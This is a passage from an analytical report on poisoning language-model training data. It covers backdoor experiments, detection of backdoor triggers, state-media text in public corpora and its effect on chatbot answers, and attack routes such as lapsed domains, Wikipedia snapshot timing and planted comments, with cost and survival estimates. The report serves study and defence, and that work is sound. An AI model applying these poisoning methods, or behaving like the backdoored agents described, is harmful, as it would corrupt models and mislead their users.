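The largest model in these pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens, while frontier developers train on trillions. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, 250 documents of the size that Souly and colleagues used would make up about 0.000004% of the text, a share nearly 40 times smaller than in their largest run. The number of documents needed may stay nearly constant at that scale too, but nobody has published a test.

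Larger models could be more or less vulnerable to poisoning. In experiments on models of at most 4 billion parameters, the agent's backdoor grew stronger with model size, but planted preferences survived post-training less well in larger models. Many developers also add a stage of especially high-quality text late in pretraining, and Hu and colleagues note that its effect on poisoning is unknown. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs to measure how well they survive. This would provide evidence from large models at little extra cost.

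The researchers also chose behaviours that were easy to measure and safe to study. A fixed malicious command is more realistic than gibberish, but it is still a memorised string. Hu and colleagues did not show that poisoning could teach an agent to adapt its attack to the computer it was using, or to write subtle security flaws into new software. Teaching those behaviours might require far more planted text.

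All four teams put the planted text directly into the training data, so the results show what happens after an attacker has got past the crawler and the filters. If one published page in 1,000 got through, an attacker would have to publish 250,000 pages to plant 250 documents. At the American Sunlight Project's estimate of 3.6 million articles a year, the Pravda network would publish that many in less than four weeks. Tests of real filters give better estimates of how many pages get through.

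### Looking for a backdoor in a finished model

A developer who suspects a backdoor can try to find its trigger. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters to test ways of doing this. They assumed the defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model for comparison.

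The simplest method was the most successful. The researchers inserted about 24,000 random tokens and the real trigger into test prompts, one at a time, and ranked them by how often each produced the unwanted behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. Three methods that searched for the trigger using the model's internal gradients never found it. They found other strings that made the model misbehave, but such strings often have the same effect on models without any backdoor.

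The look-up had an important advantage because the researchers had already put the real trigger on the list. A defender could cover every single-token trigger by trying a model's whole vocabulary. But a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens has 22.5 billion possible pairs, so searching for longer triggers soon becomes impractical. A phrase similar to the trigger is sometimes enough to set off the backdoor. When Hughes and colleagues trained a backdoor on phrases about one American politician, the names of other politicians also set it off, in some cases up to 97% of the time.

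False alarms are another problem. In one model, 97% of the random tokens produced the unwanted behaviour, so the real trigger's top ranking was uninformative. Measuring how strongly each token suppressed the model's normal safe behaviour helped separate real triggers from false alarms. Backdoors that biased the model's opinions also changed its score on a truthfulness test by up to 10 points, but the researchers measured that change against a clean version of the same model, which the defender in their scenario does not have.

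These backdoors were probably easier to detect than one from a poisoned web corpus would be. Hughes and colleagues planted them by fine-tuning, usually on data in which 10% of the examples were poisoned, and many worked on most triggered prompts. A backdoor that works on one try in a thousand would hardly stand out in such a ranking, though it could still harm someone if millions of people used the agent.

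Hu and colleagues recommend checking what an agent does as well as searching for triggers. Software can stop an agent from running an unknown program, or require a person's approval first, whatever text prompted the command. This works even if nobody finds the backdoor, but it doesn't stop a chatbot that has learned to favour one side of a political dispute, because a slanted answer involves no forbidden action.

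## Audits of training data for state-controlled text

Auditors search existing corpora for text that governments wrote or paid for, whereas in the training experiments researchers planted the text themselves. Auditors can search only public corpora, because the companies behind the leading chatbots do not disclose their training data.

### State outlets in a public corpus

In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb, a large public training corpus filtered from Common Crawl, for pages from state-owned and publicly funded media outlets. They started with State Media Monitor, a database that grades these outlets by funding, ownership and editorial independence. A language model suggested web addresses for the outlets, and the researchers checked the suggestions by hand. They then extracted every FineWeb page from the 1,183 addresses on the final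 list.

The search found 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages. About half were repeat copies of the same page from different crawls, and training a model on all of FineWeb would include these repeats.

The database covers democracies as well as dictatorships. Li and colleagues sorted its seven grades into two groups, so that the BBC, France 24 and South Korea's Yonhap count as independent, while RT, China's Xinhua and Qatar's Al Jazeera count as controlled.

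In 2025, state media made up 0.19% of FineWeb's English pages. Controlled outlets published 93% of those pages, up from 39% in 2013. Multiplying these figures shows that controlled outlets' share of the whole corpus grew little, while independent outlets' share fell almost to zero.

| Share of English pages in FineWeb | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All state media | 0.36% | 0.19% |
| Controlled outlets | 0.14% | 0.18% |
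| Independent outlets | 0.22% | 0.01% |

Li and colleagues applied the database's 2025 grades to every year, although some outlets' grades have changed. Most importantly, the database moved the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America and Radio Free Asia, from independent to controlled in 2025. The agency's outlets supplied about 9.2 million English pages, compared with 8.3 million from all Russian state media, so many of the pages counted as controlled come from US outlets. With the 2022 grades, the controlled share still rose from 33% to 82%.

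The state-controlled share of pages rose in two jumps, for different reasons. In 2016, the number of controlled pages more than doubled while the number of independent pages held steady. In the latest jump, the number of independent pages fell several-fold while the number of controlled pages changed much less. Li and colleagues attribute the latest jump to independent publishers blocking web crawlers.

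### News sites that block AI crawlers

A website's owner can post a file called robots.txt that lists the pages that crawlers should avoid. Crawlers can ignore it, but the major AI companies' crawlers generally comply.

Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, examined the robots.txt files of 3,179 reputable news sites and 493 misinformation sites, as rated by Media Bias/Fact Check. At least one AI crawler was barred by 60.0% of the reputable sites, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Between 40% and 50% of the reputable sites barred Common Crawl's crawler. Archived copies of the files show that blocking by reputable sites rose from 23% in September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced its crawler, to nearly 60% in May 2025. The timing fits well with the trend in FineWeb, where the controlled share of state media was about 70% in late 2023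 and passed 80% within months.

Other surveys found similar blocking, although the rates depend on which sites the researchers include. Search Engine Journal reports that 79 of 100 leading American and British news sites blocked at least one crawler that gathers training data. In the same survey, 34% of the top 50 sites blocked all 11 AI crawlers, according to Press Gazette's *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training*. Stan Ventures' *News Publishers Are Increasingly Blocking AI Bots*, a marketing company's post, lists the BBC among them. If that is right, it would explain much of the missing independent text, because British state media had supplied more than 6 million English pages. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from a standards body for the news industry, covers about 500 publishers. Half blocked no AI crawler, but 41.3% blocked Common Crawl's,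 the most frequently blocked.

State outlets have less reason than Western publishers to block AI crawlers. The think tank FDD (2026) points out that state outlets are usually free to read, while many Western publishers charge readers and want AI companies to pay as well. Thunderbit, a company that sells web-scraping software, found that 88% of the German news sites in its sample blocked AI crawlers and none of the Russian ones did, though the Russian figure may be based on few sites.

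Li and colleagues inferred the cause from page counts and did not check each outlet's robots.txt file, but the supporting evidence makes their explanation probably right. The effect of blocking on a finished model is less clear. A block does not remove pages that Common Crawl saved in earlier years, so a developer who trains on old crawls still gets plenty of BBC reporting from before 2023. The gap should be widest for recent events. Some developers also license news. FT Strategies' *Robots.txt as strategic intent* notes that OpenAI has licensing deals with TIME and News Corp, and that such contracts can cover training, live look-up or an archive. Public crawls are therefore a poor guide to how much independent news the largest companies have.

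### Small languages and narrow topics

State media makes up a much larger share of the corpus in some languages than in others. The table uses the multilingual version of FineWeb, which includes data up to mid-2024.

| Language | State media's share of all pages | Share of those pages from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 8.3% | 62.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
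| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
| Russian | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 0.2% | 74.8% |

The remaining Uyghur pages come from ungraded outlets. The state-controlled group also includes Radio Free Asia, which has reported extensively on China's detention of Uyghurs, so the pages in that group do not necessarily come from outlets controlled by Beijing.

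The high percentages partly reflect how little text exists in these languages. The Uyghur corpus has only 166,000 pages, so a government would need far fewer pages to dominate it than to dominate the English corpus.

State media that supply a small share of a language's text can still supply a large share of its text on one topic. FineWeb contains more than 50 times as many English pages from Russian state media as from Ukrainian state media. Li and colleagues extracted factual statements from a set of these articles and grouped them by subject. On most subjects related to Crimea, Russian outlets supplied 95–99% of the statements. The Russian outlets wrote that the peninsula "rejoined Russia", while Ukrainian outlets wrote that Russia "annexed" it. The comparison leaves out private and foreign media, so it does not measure the share of all English text about Crimea that is Russian.

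### From Chinese state media to chatbot answers

Finding state text in a corpus does not show that the text changes a model. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) used six studies to try to follow such text from Chinese newspapers to chatbots' answers. China's government sends newspapers scripts to print, and the researchers had 530,694 articles that earlier work had traced to these scripts. They added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

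They first looked for this wording in the 189 million Chinese documents of CulturaX, another public corpus derived from Common Crawl. They broke each document into overlapping five-word sequences and scored its overlap with the state articles. For two documents of equal length with no repeated sequences, the score is the fraction of sequences they share. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, scored 0.2 or more, which the researchers counted as a match. Among documents that mentioned the full meetings of the Communist Party's Central Committee, 24% matched.

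Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. Much of the rest was probably copied or reposted, so a developer who excluded official sites would still keep most of this text. Copying may also explain why Li and colleagues, who counted only pages on the outlets' own sites, found so much less state media in Chinese. Their figure of about 0.2% matches 12% of 1.64%, although the two teams used different corpora and lists of sites.

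Waight and colleagues found 41 times as many documents matching state media as pages from Chinese Wikipedia. That comparison is uneven because it counts copies of state media but not of Wikipedia. When they matched Wikipedia's text in a similar way, the ratio was 12 to one.

CulturaX is public, but commercial training data is not, so the researchers tested whether commercial models had memorised state wording. They chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state articles, gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first half of each, and checked whether the models produced something close to the second half. They did so for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from the rest of CulturaX. The models' training data therefore probably included this wording, though not necessarily the official pages it came from.

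The causal evidence comes from a training experiment. Waight and colleagues started with Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, which had been trained on little Chinese text. They continued pretraining separate versions on three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics, and random web pages. They then gave every version the same post-training in English and asked each one 144 political questions about China.

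After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that GPT-4o judged more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The other two sets raised the figure by less, so the scripts had an effect beyond that of training on Chinese text or Chinese news. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model said it was, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democracy. The effect carried over to languages that share written characters with simplified Chinese, most strongly to traditional Chinese and Japanese.

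The researchers saved the model after every 6,400 documents, so 6,400 was their first measurement rather than a threshold, and fewer might have been enough. But the conditions favoured a large effect. The scripted articles came last in pretraining, when they were likely to have the most influence, and the model had seen little Chinese text before them. In a commercial corpus, the same articles would be scattered among billions of documents. Waight and colleagues describe the experiment as showing a plausible mechanism, and they repeated it on Llama 3.1.

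The shift survived post-training, whereas in Graf and colleagues' experiment, post-training removed most of the preference they had planted for Boeing over Airbus. One possible reason is that post-training in English had little effect on the model's behavior in Chinese.

### Comparing answers across languages

If state media has influenced commercial models, their answers should be more favourable to a government in the language its media uses. Waight and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and English, then translated the answers so that nine human raters could not tell which was which. For questions about China, the raters judged the answer to the Chinese-language version more favourable 75.3% of the time. For other questions the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. Using language models as judges, the researchers found the same pattern in GPT-4o and two Claude models,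 and again with questions about Xi or the Communist Party that people had asked online.

Only the language of the question differed, so language caused the difference in the answers. The design cannot show why the models answered differently in Chinese. State media in the training data is one possible cause, but ordinary Chinese users may also write more favourably about their country, and companies may post-train their models differently in each language.

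The last study compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of a language's speakers. The less press freedom a country had, the more favourable the models were to its government in its own language than in English. The pattern held when the researchers compared against Spanish or Chinese instead of English. This is a correlation, and other differences between the countries could explain it.

Censorship could produce the same pattern even without state articles in the corpus. In the earlier formula, *m* / (*m* + *t*), a government can increase its share by publishing more text, which raises *m*, or by preventing others from publishing criticism, which lowers *t*. A developer who filters out the government's articles still cannot recover criticism that nobody was allowed to publish.

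In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers write that peer review took almost a year and a half, and that AI companies had essentially retired the models in the paper by the time it appeared. They therefore repeated the memorisation test, the Chinese–English comparison and the 37-country study on newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and report that the findings held.

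Newer models completed more of the state phrases from memory, but part of the increase may come from a change in the test. According to *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website, the researchers instructed only the newer models to continue the text without comment. They also changed the 37-country study, leaving out questions that a model refused to answer. *Cross-National Audit* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, refused 33.6% of the questions and GPT-5.5 only 2.5%, so the results for DeepSeek may omit many of the most sensitive topics.

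Comparing a model's answers across languages also misses a model that favours a government in all of them. *Cross-Model Audit* gives the example of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which favours China in both English and Chinese. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* points out that Chinese regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive content, so the developer may have trained the model to answer this way, and the bias need not come from the training data.

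### Covert networks in Common Crawl

Most of the articles in these audits come from established news organisations, but DFRLab also searched Common Crawl for material from covert operations. The archive held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site's robots.txt file and page directory made it easy to crawl, and DFRLab suggests that Common Crawl's software had also begun to rate the site as more valuable. The site still added pages much faster than Common Crawl saved them. If all 40,000 pages had been in a single crawl of 2 billion items, they would have made up 0.002% of it.

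DFRLab is more confident than the evidence allows when it argues that this much propaganda "will almost certainly skew" future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. The count includes text that developers' filters may remove, and many Pravda articles duplicate one another. The 250-document result that DFRLab cites concerned a backdoor, which relies on a trigger, and Pravda's articles have none. DFRLab tested Llama 3.1, which predates most of the articles, so the test cannot show whether they influence models' answers.

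DFRLab was able to test older material by giving the version of Llama 3.1 without post-training the first sentence of a January 2023 RT article, which repeated a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model produced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times in 2023. This is strong evidence that the text reached the training data. However, a model that can recite an article when given its opening will not necessarily repeat the article's false claim when a user asks about it.

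The same test failed on articles from Reliable Russian News, a Doppelgänger site, although Common Crawl had saved nearly 10,000 of its pages. Llama may have trained on these articles without being able to recite them, because models memorise only a small part of their training data, mainly text that appears many times. DFRLab took the failure as a sign that the operation had made little progress. It is right that archived pages do not always reach a model, but the test cannot rule out that these did.

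Glassbridge is Google's name for a group of Chinese public-relations firms that spread state media through fake news sites. It mostly failed to get its articles into training data because its pages load them by script. DFRLab found no article text in any of the archived copies it checked. This accidental protection did not cover the press releases on the same sites, which load normally. Llama reproduced almost word for word a release in which the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN announced a documentary about the Iraq War. PR Newswire, a commercial distributor, also carried the release, so the model could have learned it from another site.

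### Ordinary publishing or poisoning

Data poisoning is deliberate by definition, so most of the state text in these audits does not count as poison. Xinhua was writing for human readers long before chatbots existed, and it publishes legally under its own name. Waight and colleagues say the mechanism resembles poisoning but "does not necessarily require intent". *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say*, by Clark and Kiderra, quotes Margaret Roberts, one of the researchers, as saying that the results are not evidence that governments control their media "with chatbots in mind". A definition based on effect alone would also cover much harmless publishing. For example, Waight and colleagues found signs in a smaller test that countries' official vaccine schedules influence models in a similar way.

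The argument for calling state-controlled text poisoning is that it changes the model in the same way whatever the publisher intended. A developer cannot know a government's intent, and governments that did not think about chatbots in the past now have a reason to. Li and colleagues write that English-language state media "increasingly serves to influence AI systems", although page counts cannot establish a purpose. States also sometimes hide their role in publishing, so a reader of a commercial Chinese newspaper may be unable to tell that a government office wrote an article.

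The narrower definition is more useful because the two problems call for different responses. A developer can reasonably exclude a site that hides who runs it, much as Meta removes networks of accounts for concealment but only labels state broadcasters. Excluding every state outlet would do more damage, because it would remove the BBC and the roughly 7% of Māori pages that come from independent public broadcasters. Excluding only controlled outlets would mean relying on disputed grades that can change from year to year, as Voice of America's did. It would also discard a lot of harmless text, such as a South African report on a forthcoming album by the singer Davido, which is among the controlled articles in Li and colleagues' dataset.

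When the problem is an imbalance of sources, a developer can also add text from other publishers. In English, the developer could pay some of the news organisations that now block crawlers. This would be much harder in Uyghur or Turkmen, which have few independent publishers.

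## Tests of crawling and filtering against planted text

State outlets publish mostly on their own websites, which a developer can exclude. An attacker can also plant text on other people's websites, which a list of suspect outlets would not cover. That text enters the training data only if a crawler collects it and the developer's filters keep it. Two research teams have estimated how often this would happen, without planting anything on the live web.

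### Lapsed domains and predictable snapshots

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found that an attacker could be sure of getting material into collections of captioned pictures. The publishers of these collections usually release only a list of web addresses and captions, because storing billions of pictures is expensive and raises copyright problems. Each user then downloads the pictures separately. Some of the addresses belong to domains whose owners have stopped paying for them, and anyone who buys such a domain can decide what later users download from it.

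An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million pictures, for $60 a year, and at least 0.05% for $1,000. Across the ten datasets in the original study, $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the largest and 0.61% of a small collection of faces from 2014. Older datasets tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed, but new ones are exposed too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release 0.1% of its pictures were already on lapsed domains that cost less than $1,000 in total.

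The researchers bought six domains from each dataset, set them to return only error messages, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already poisoned them this way, and found none.

Text corpora are less exposed to this trick because Common Crawl stores the pages themselves. Everyone who uses an old crawl gets the same text, and the new owner of a domain can affect only future crawls.

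Carlini and colleagues found that the weak point in text data was the timing of Wikipedia's snapshots, the regular copies of the whole encyclopedia that Wikipedia asks developers to use instead of crawling the site. The English snapshot took nearly a day to make and covered the articles in a predictable order. Someone could therefore add a falsehood to an article shortly before it was copied, and the snapshot would preserve it even if an editor soon removed it from the live page.

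Using public records of past edits, the researchers estimated that at least 6.5% of such edits to English articles would have ended up in a snapshot. Of the 35 other language editions they examined, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, and the highest estimate was 25.3%. Nobody could have poisoned 6.5% of Wikipedia this way, because editing limits and bans would have stopped anyone who tried to edit thousands of articles at once. However, a few hundred successful edits might be enough for a simple backdoor.

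### What happened to the fixes

Carlini and colleagues proposed protecting the picture collections by publishing a cryptographic hash of each file. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes, so a user's software can discard any picture that no longer matches. The maintainers of six datasets adopted hashes, and the researchers added optional hash checking to the most popular downloading tool. But three datasets released after the paper have no hashes. Hashes also do little good if nobody checks them, and most of the download scripts the researchers examined ignored the hashes that two older datasets already had.

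Rejecting every picture that fails a hash check can discard many harmless ones. Of 3.3 million pictures in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the other 1.8 million had probably changed for innocent reasons, such as a website resizing its images. A user who required a match would lose 62% of the available pictures to keep out what might be a handful of poisoned ones.

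For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in random order over 24 hours. Editors took an average of 2.5 hours to undo a bad edit, so if an attacker could not predict when an article would be copied, editors would usually undo the edit first. The researchers estimated that this would protect 1 − 2.5/24, or about 90%, of articles. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors made in that time. Editors undid half of the bad edits in the sample within five minutes and 90% within a day, so waiting a day would leave a fifth as many bad edits in the snapshot as waiting five minutes.

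Both fixes rely on someone noticing the edit. They would do little about plausible hoaxes that last for months. Waiting for trusted editors would not have helped on Croatian Wikipedia, where the trusted editors were the problem.

Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. In January 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation decided to publish a new type of snapshot and to produce snapshots once a month instead of twice, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), a task in the foundation's public software tracker. The new files come from a stored table of page histories, as Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* explains. The stated aim was a more reliable service. Neither task mentions random ordering or a delay for review, but fewer snapshots give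 an attacker fewer chances. Developers can also act without waiting for Wikimedia, because Wikipedia publishes the time of every edit and they can use it to remove any text that editors deleted soon after the snapshot.

### From a comment section to a corpus

Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large public training corpus. Most of the rest comes from Common Crawl, where an attacker cannot know which pages will pass filtering. Graf and colleagues used a method they call HALFLIFE to estimate the probability that text planted in the comment sections of ordinary websites ends up in a training corpus. The method breaks this probability into three parts.

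The researchers first scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced real comments in saved copies of pages with planted questions and answers, and ran a program that extracts the main text from a web page. The planted comment remained in the extracted text 71.9% of the time. Finally, they ran the extracted pages through Dolma 3's filters. Rules on matters such as length and repetition let 28.8% of the pages through. Of those, 40.4% passed the English-language filter, and 47.1% of the pages still left passed a quality filter, so 5.5% of the extracted pages passed all the filters.

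Multiplying the three parts gives

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13%. Planting 250 documents, the number that was enough for a gibberish backdoor, would therefore take 250 / 0.0013, or about 190,000 attempts.

Most of those attempts would reach pages without comments. If the attacker posts only where comments exist, the first factor no longer applies, and the attack would need about 6,300 comments (250 / (0.719 × 0.055)). A small team could write that many, and a chatbot could generate them in an afternoon.

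But 250 comments contain much less text than the 250 documents in that backdoor experiment. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, while the documents averaged nearly 1,700 tokens. Matching the experiment's 420,000 tokens would take 8,400 surviving comments, or about 212,000 posted. Longer comments would reduce that number but might attract more attention.

The estimate also leaves out the websites' own defences. Graf and colleagues posted test comments only on their own sites, and acknowledge that real sites may have protections that a saved page does not reveal. In their breakdown of comment platforms, only 23% of the pages with comments let people post without an account. Many sites also filter spam, and a moderator may delete a comment before the next crawl. If these defences stopped 99 comments in every 100, the attacker would have to post 21 million. The number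 needed could therefore be anywhere from several thousand to tens of millions, depending mostly on spam filters that nobody has tested for this purpose. Even the high figure is much smaller than the volume of Storm's pharmacy spam.

The researchers correctly point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl's pages is a larger share than Wikipedia has of Dolma 3. To reach that share, an attacker would have to comment on every page that has comments, about 68 million in a crawl of 2 billion pages. The comparison describes how exposed the corpus is, but no plausible campaign would fill all of that space.

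The filters removed most of the planted comments, but almost entirely by accident, when they discarded pages for being too short, too repetitive or in the wrong language. They kept 7.2% of pages with their original comments and 5.5% of pages with planted ones, a difference the researchers do not consider significant. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 rewrite planted comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but their survival rate did not significantly improve. Both results make sense if the filters score a page as a whole, because a sentence or two at the bottom of a long article hardly changes the score.

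Removing duplicate pages made no difference either, because the same comment can appear under thousands of different articles. The Pravda network, by contrast, copies whole articles. A developer could catch repeated comments by comparing paragraphs instead of whole pages, but an attacker could have a model reword each comment.

### Advertisements and paraphrased text

Buying advertisements on other people's websites fails to get an attacker's text into Common Crawl, because most online advertisements are not part of the page that a website sends out. The page contains an empty slot, which a script fills after advertisers have bid for the space, and Common Crawl does not run scripts. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in its archive and found that 93% were empty placeholders and none contained a text advertisement.

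They then loaded 10,000 of the pages in a browser that runs scripts. Three-quarters of the slots now held an advertisement, but inside a separate frame whose contents the surrounding page cannot read, so a crawler collecting the page's text would still miss it. About 6% of the slots produced readable text. The examples the researchers inspected were either topic suggestions generated by Google or stray pieces of code, and none came from an advertiser.

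This protection is accidental, like the one that kept Glassbridge's articles out of Common Crawl, and it covers only advertisements that an outside network places automatically. The researchers did not test sponsored articles, which a publisher puts on its own pages as ordinary text. CGTN's press release about its Iraq War documentary shows that paid text of that kind can reach a model.

Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. To see what this does to planted text, Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase 257 to 310 poisoned pages for each of four attacks.

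| What the attacker planted | Share of pages where it survived rewriting |
|---|---|
| A claim that one company is better than another | 65.3% |
| The trigger for a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers | 6.7% |
| A trigger followed by gibberish | 1.2% |
| A trigger followed by a repeated instruction | 1.0% |

Paraphrasing preserves meaning, so it keeps claims but drops meaningless strings of characters. In the second attack, the harmful answers survived on 70% of the pages, but without the trigger they no longer formed a backdoor.

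Clean post-training had nearly the opposite effect in the training experiments, where it removed most of a planted preference but left an agent's backdoor almost intact. A developer who used both rewriting and clean post-training might therefore weaken both kinds of attack. But the most effective trigger in the agent experiment was ordinary text, which a paraphrase might keep. Rewriting also protects a model only if the developer leaves out the original pages, and the developer must run a model over the whole corpus, however small the attack.

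### Blocking websites or judging pages

None of the filters so far screened for propaganda. Tilde, a Latvian language-technology company, tried to remove it from the training data for a 30-billion-parameter model that covers 34 European languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company first excluded websites on public and custom blocklists, including lists targeting sites that European regulators have banned for spreading propaganda. The team still found strongly anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material in Russian in the remaining data.

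They then sorted the Russian text into 200 topics, using a statistical method that groups documents by the words they share. They deleted every topic whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues, about 5% of the Russian documents. This filter takes few resources, and a publisher cannot escape it by moving to a new domain. But it removes text on a subject whether or not the text is propaganda, so it also removed independent Russian-language reporting on the war. In the earlier formula, *m* / (*m* + *t*), the filter reduces *t* along with *m*, which leaves less Russian text opposing any propaganda that gets through. The filter also covered only Russian, while the Pravda network publishes in dozens of languages.

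How much a blocklist misses depends on what a developer wants it to catch. *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) used four search engines and nine languages in January 2024 to collect search results on 20 recurring pro-Kremlin narratives, such as the claim that Western sanctions mainly hurt Europe. Trained annotators read 2,183 of the pages and judged that 388 of them (18%) supported the narrative in question.

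The researchers then tested automatic methods against these judgements. Two numbers describe how well a method works. Precision is the share of flagged pages that really support a narrative, and recall is the share of supporting pages that the method flags. A method that flags everything has perfect recall and terrible precision. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

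It runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if both numbers are high. The table shows results for methods that used an English translation, and for a blocklist that combined four public lists of propaganda websites and did not use the page's content.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | 43% | 35% | 0.39 |
| SetFit, a small model trained on the annotated pages | 61% | 44% | 0.51 |
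| GPT-5-nano | 65% | 76% | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73% | 69% | 0.71 |

The best result was 0.73, which GPT-5.4 reached when it was given the pages in their original languages. GPT-5-nano came close and is much cheaper, which matters to anyone who has to check billions of pages.

The blocklist missed 251 of the 388 supporting pages. Of those, 69% were on the sites of mainstream news outlets, governments, international organisations or fact-checkers. The blocklist did best in Russian, with an F1 of 0.64, and worst in Hindi and German, with 0.04 and 0.07. It found 41% of the supporting pages on news sites but only 3% of those on research institutes' sites. The Russian operation in Latin America disguised itself as a research institute.

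These results make blocklists look worse at stopping data poisoning than they are. The list missed a commentary in *taz*, a German daily, which argued that sanctions were hurting Europe more than Russia. A German journalist may believe that without any help from Moscow, so the article does not count as planted text here. A blocklist is meant to catch sites that a government runs, and SWARM does not measure how many of those sites the list catches. But even a complete list of state websites would miss copies of their text on other sites, where Waight and colleagues found most of the matching Chinese text.

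A model that reads each page can catch such copies even after the publisher changes domains. It would also delete the *taz* commentary. Meta's rule against concealment would spare the commentary, but a developer cannot apply that rule from a page's text alone. A filter that removes every page supporting a Russian narrative would remove a good deal of sincere European opinion.

The problem is worse when propaganda is rare. The precision and recall in the table imply that GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged about 99 of the 1,795 pages that did not support a narrative, or 5.5%. At the same rates, in a corpus of 10,000 pages on these topics where 1% support a narrative, the model would find 69 of the 100 supporting pages and wrongly flag about 545 others. The developer would throw away about eight harmless pages for every supporting page it removed. A stricter threshold would save some of the harmless pages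 but miss more propaganda.

Newer models may do better, but only up to a point, because people disagree about these pages too. The annotators' agreement scored 0.54, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They disagreed most about narratives that are matters of interpretation, such as whether Western media censor important information. GPT-5-nano typically erred by treating a page that discussed a narrative as if it endorsed it, and human annotators tended to make the same mistake. The models also had to be told which narratives to look for, through a list of 20 yes-or-no questions, so this method will miss a new narrative until someone adds it to the list.

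### Defences inside the corpus

Graf and colleagues suggest, but did not test, having extraction software recognise comments so that a developer can remove them or filter them separately. This would take little effort because a few platforms account for most comment sections, and WordPress alone appears on 85% of the pages with comments. Removing comments would almost completely stop attacks through them, but the developer would lose genuine discussion, and an attacker could turn to forums, where the discussion is the whole page.

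Developers could also give less weight to text from pages where anyone can post anonymously. This wastes less data than deleting the text, but it helps only if text from people with accounts is safer. Accounts cost a few cents each, so having to buy them would slow down a spammer more than a government.

Comparing crawls over time seems the most promising method for older pages. If a 2015 article has gained three new comments since the last crawl, all praising the same company, a developer can remove the comments and keep the article. The comparison could also reveal that a lapsed domain has a new owner, for example when a gardening site suddenly begins to cover the war in Ukraine. Common Crawl has years of crawls to compare. However, the method cannot help with new pages, including news articles, because they have no earlier version.

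Carlini and colleagues also considered trusting information from the open web only if it appears on many different websites. That would stop someone who controls one page, but it would favour an operation that publishes the same article on 97 sites. A developer would have to work out which sites are independent. VIGINUM did this for the Pravda network by tracing shared infrastructure, which a page's text alone would not have shown. Carlini and colleagues conclude that the web has no trusted original to compare a crawl with, and that deciding which domains to trust is "ad-hoc at best".

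Outsiders can assess these defences only when developers publish their methods. Dolma 3's filters are public, so Graf and colleagues could estimate the chance of inclusion, and Tilde describes its filtering in detail, including its punctuation thresholds. Graf and colleagues caution that the major AI companies, whose training data is not public, may use different crawlers and filters from those they tested. The 0.13% estimate could therefore be too high or too low for GPT or Claude.

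An attacker can practise against a public filter, which is a reason to keep filters secret. In the one test of this, GPT-4.1 practised against Dolma 3's filters for several rounds and gained almost nothing. Attackers might learn to evade a filter that detects planted text more easily than one that scores whole pages, so a company could reasonably keep the details of such a filter private. It could still run the HALFLIFE calculation on its own data and publish the percentage, which would give an attacker very little help in improving the attack.

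## Experiments and cases on human ratings and user feedback

A rating is usually a single click that gives no reason, so it lacks the text that a filter could examine in a planted web page. Developers have to judge a rating instead by who gave it, how it compares with other people's ratings, and how it changes the model.

### Who rates the answers

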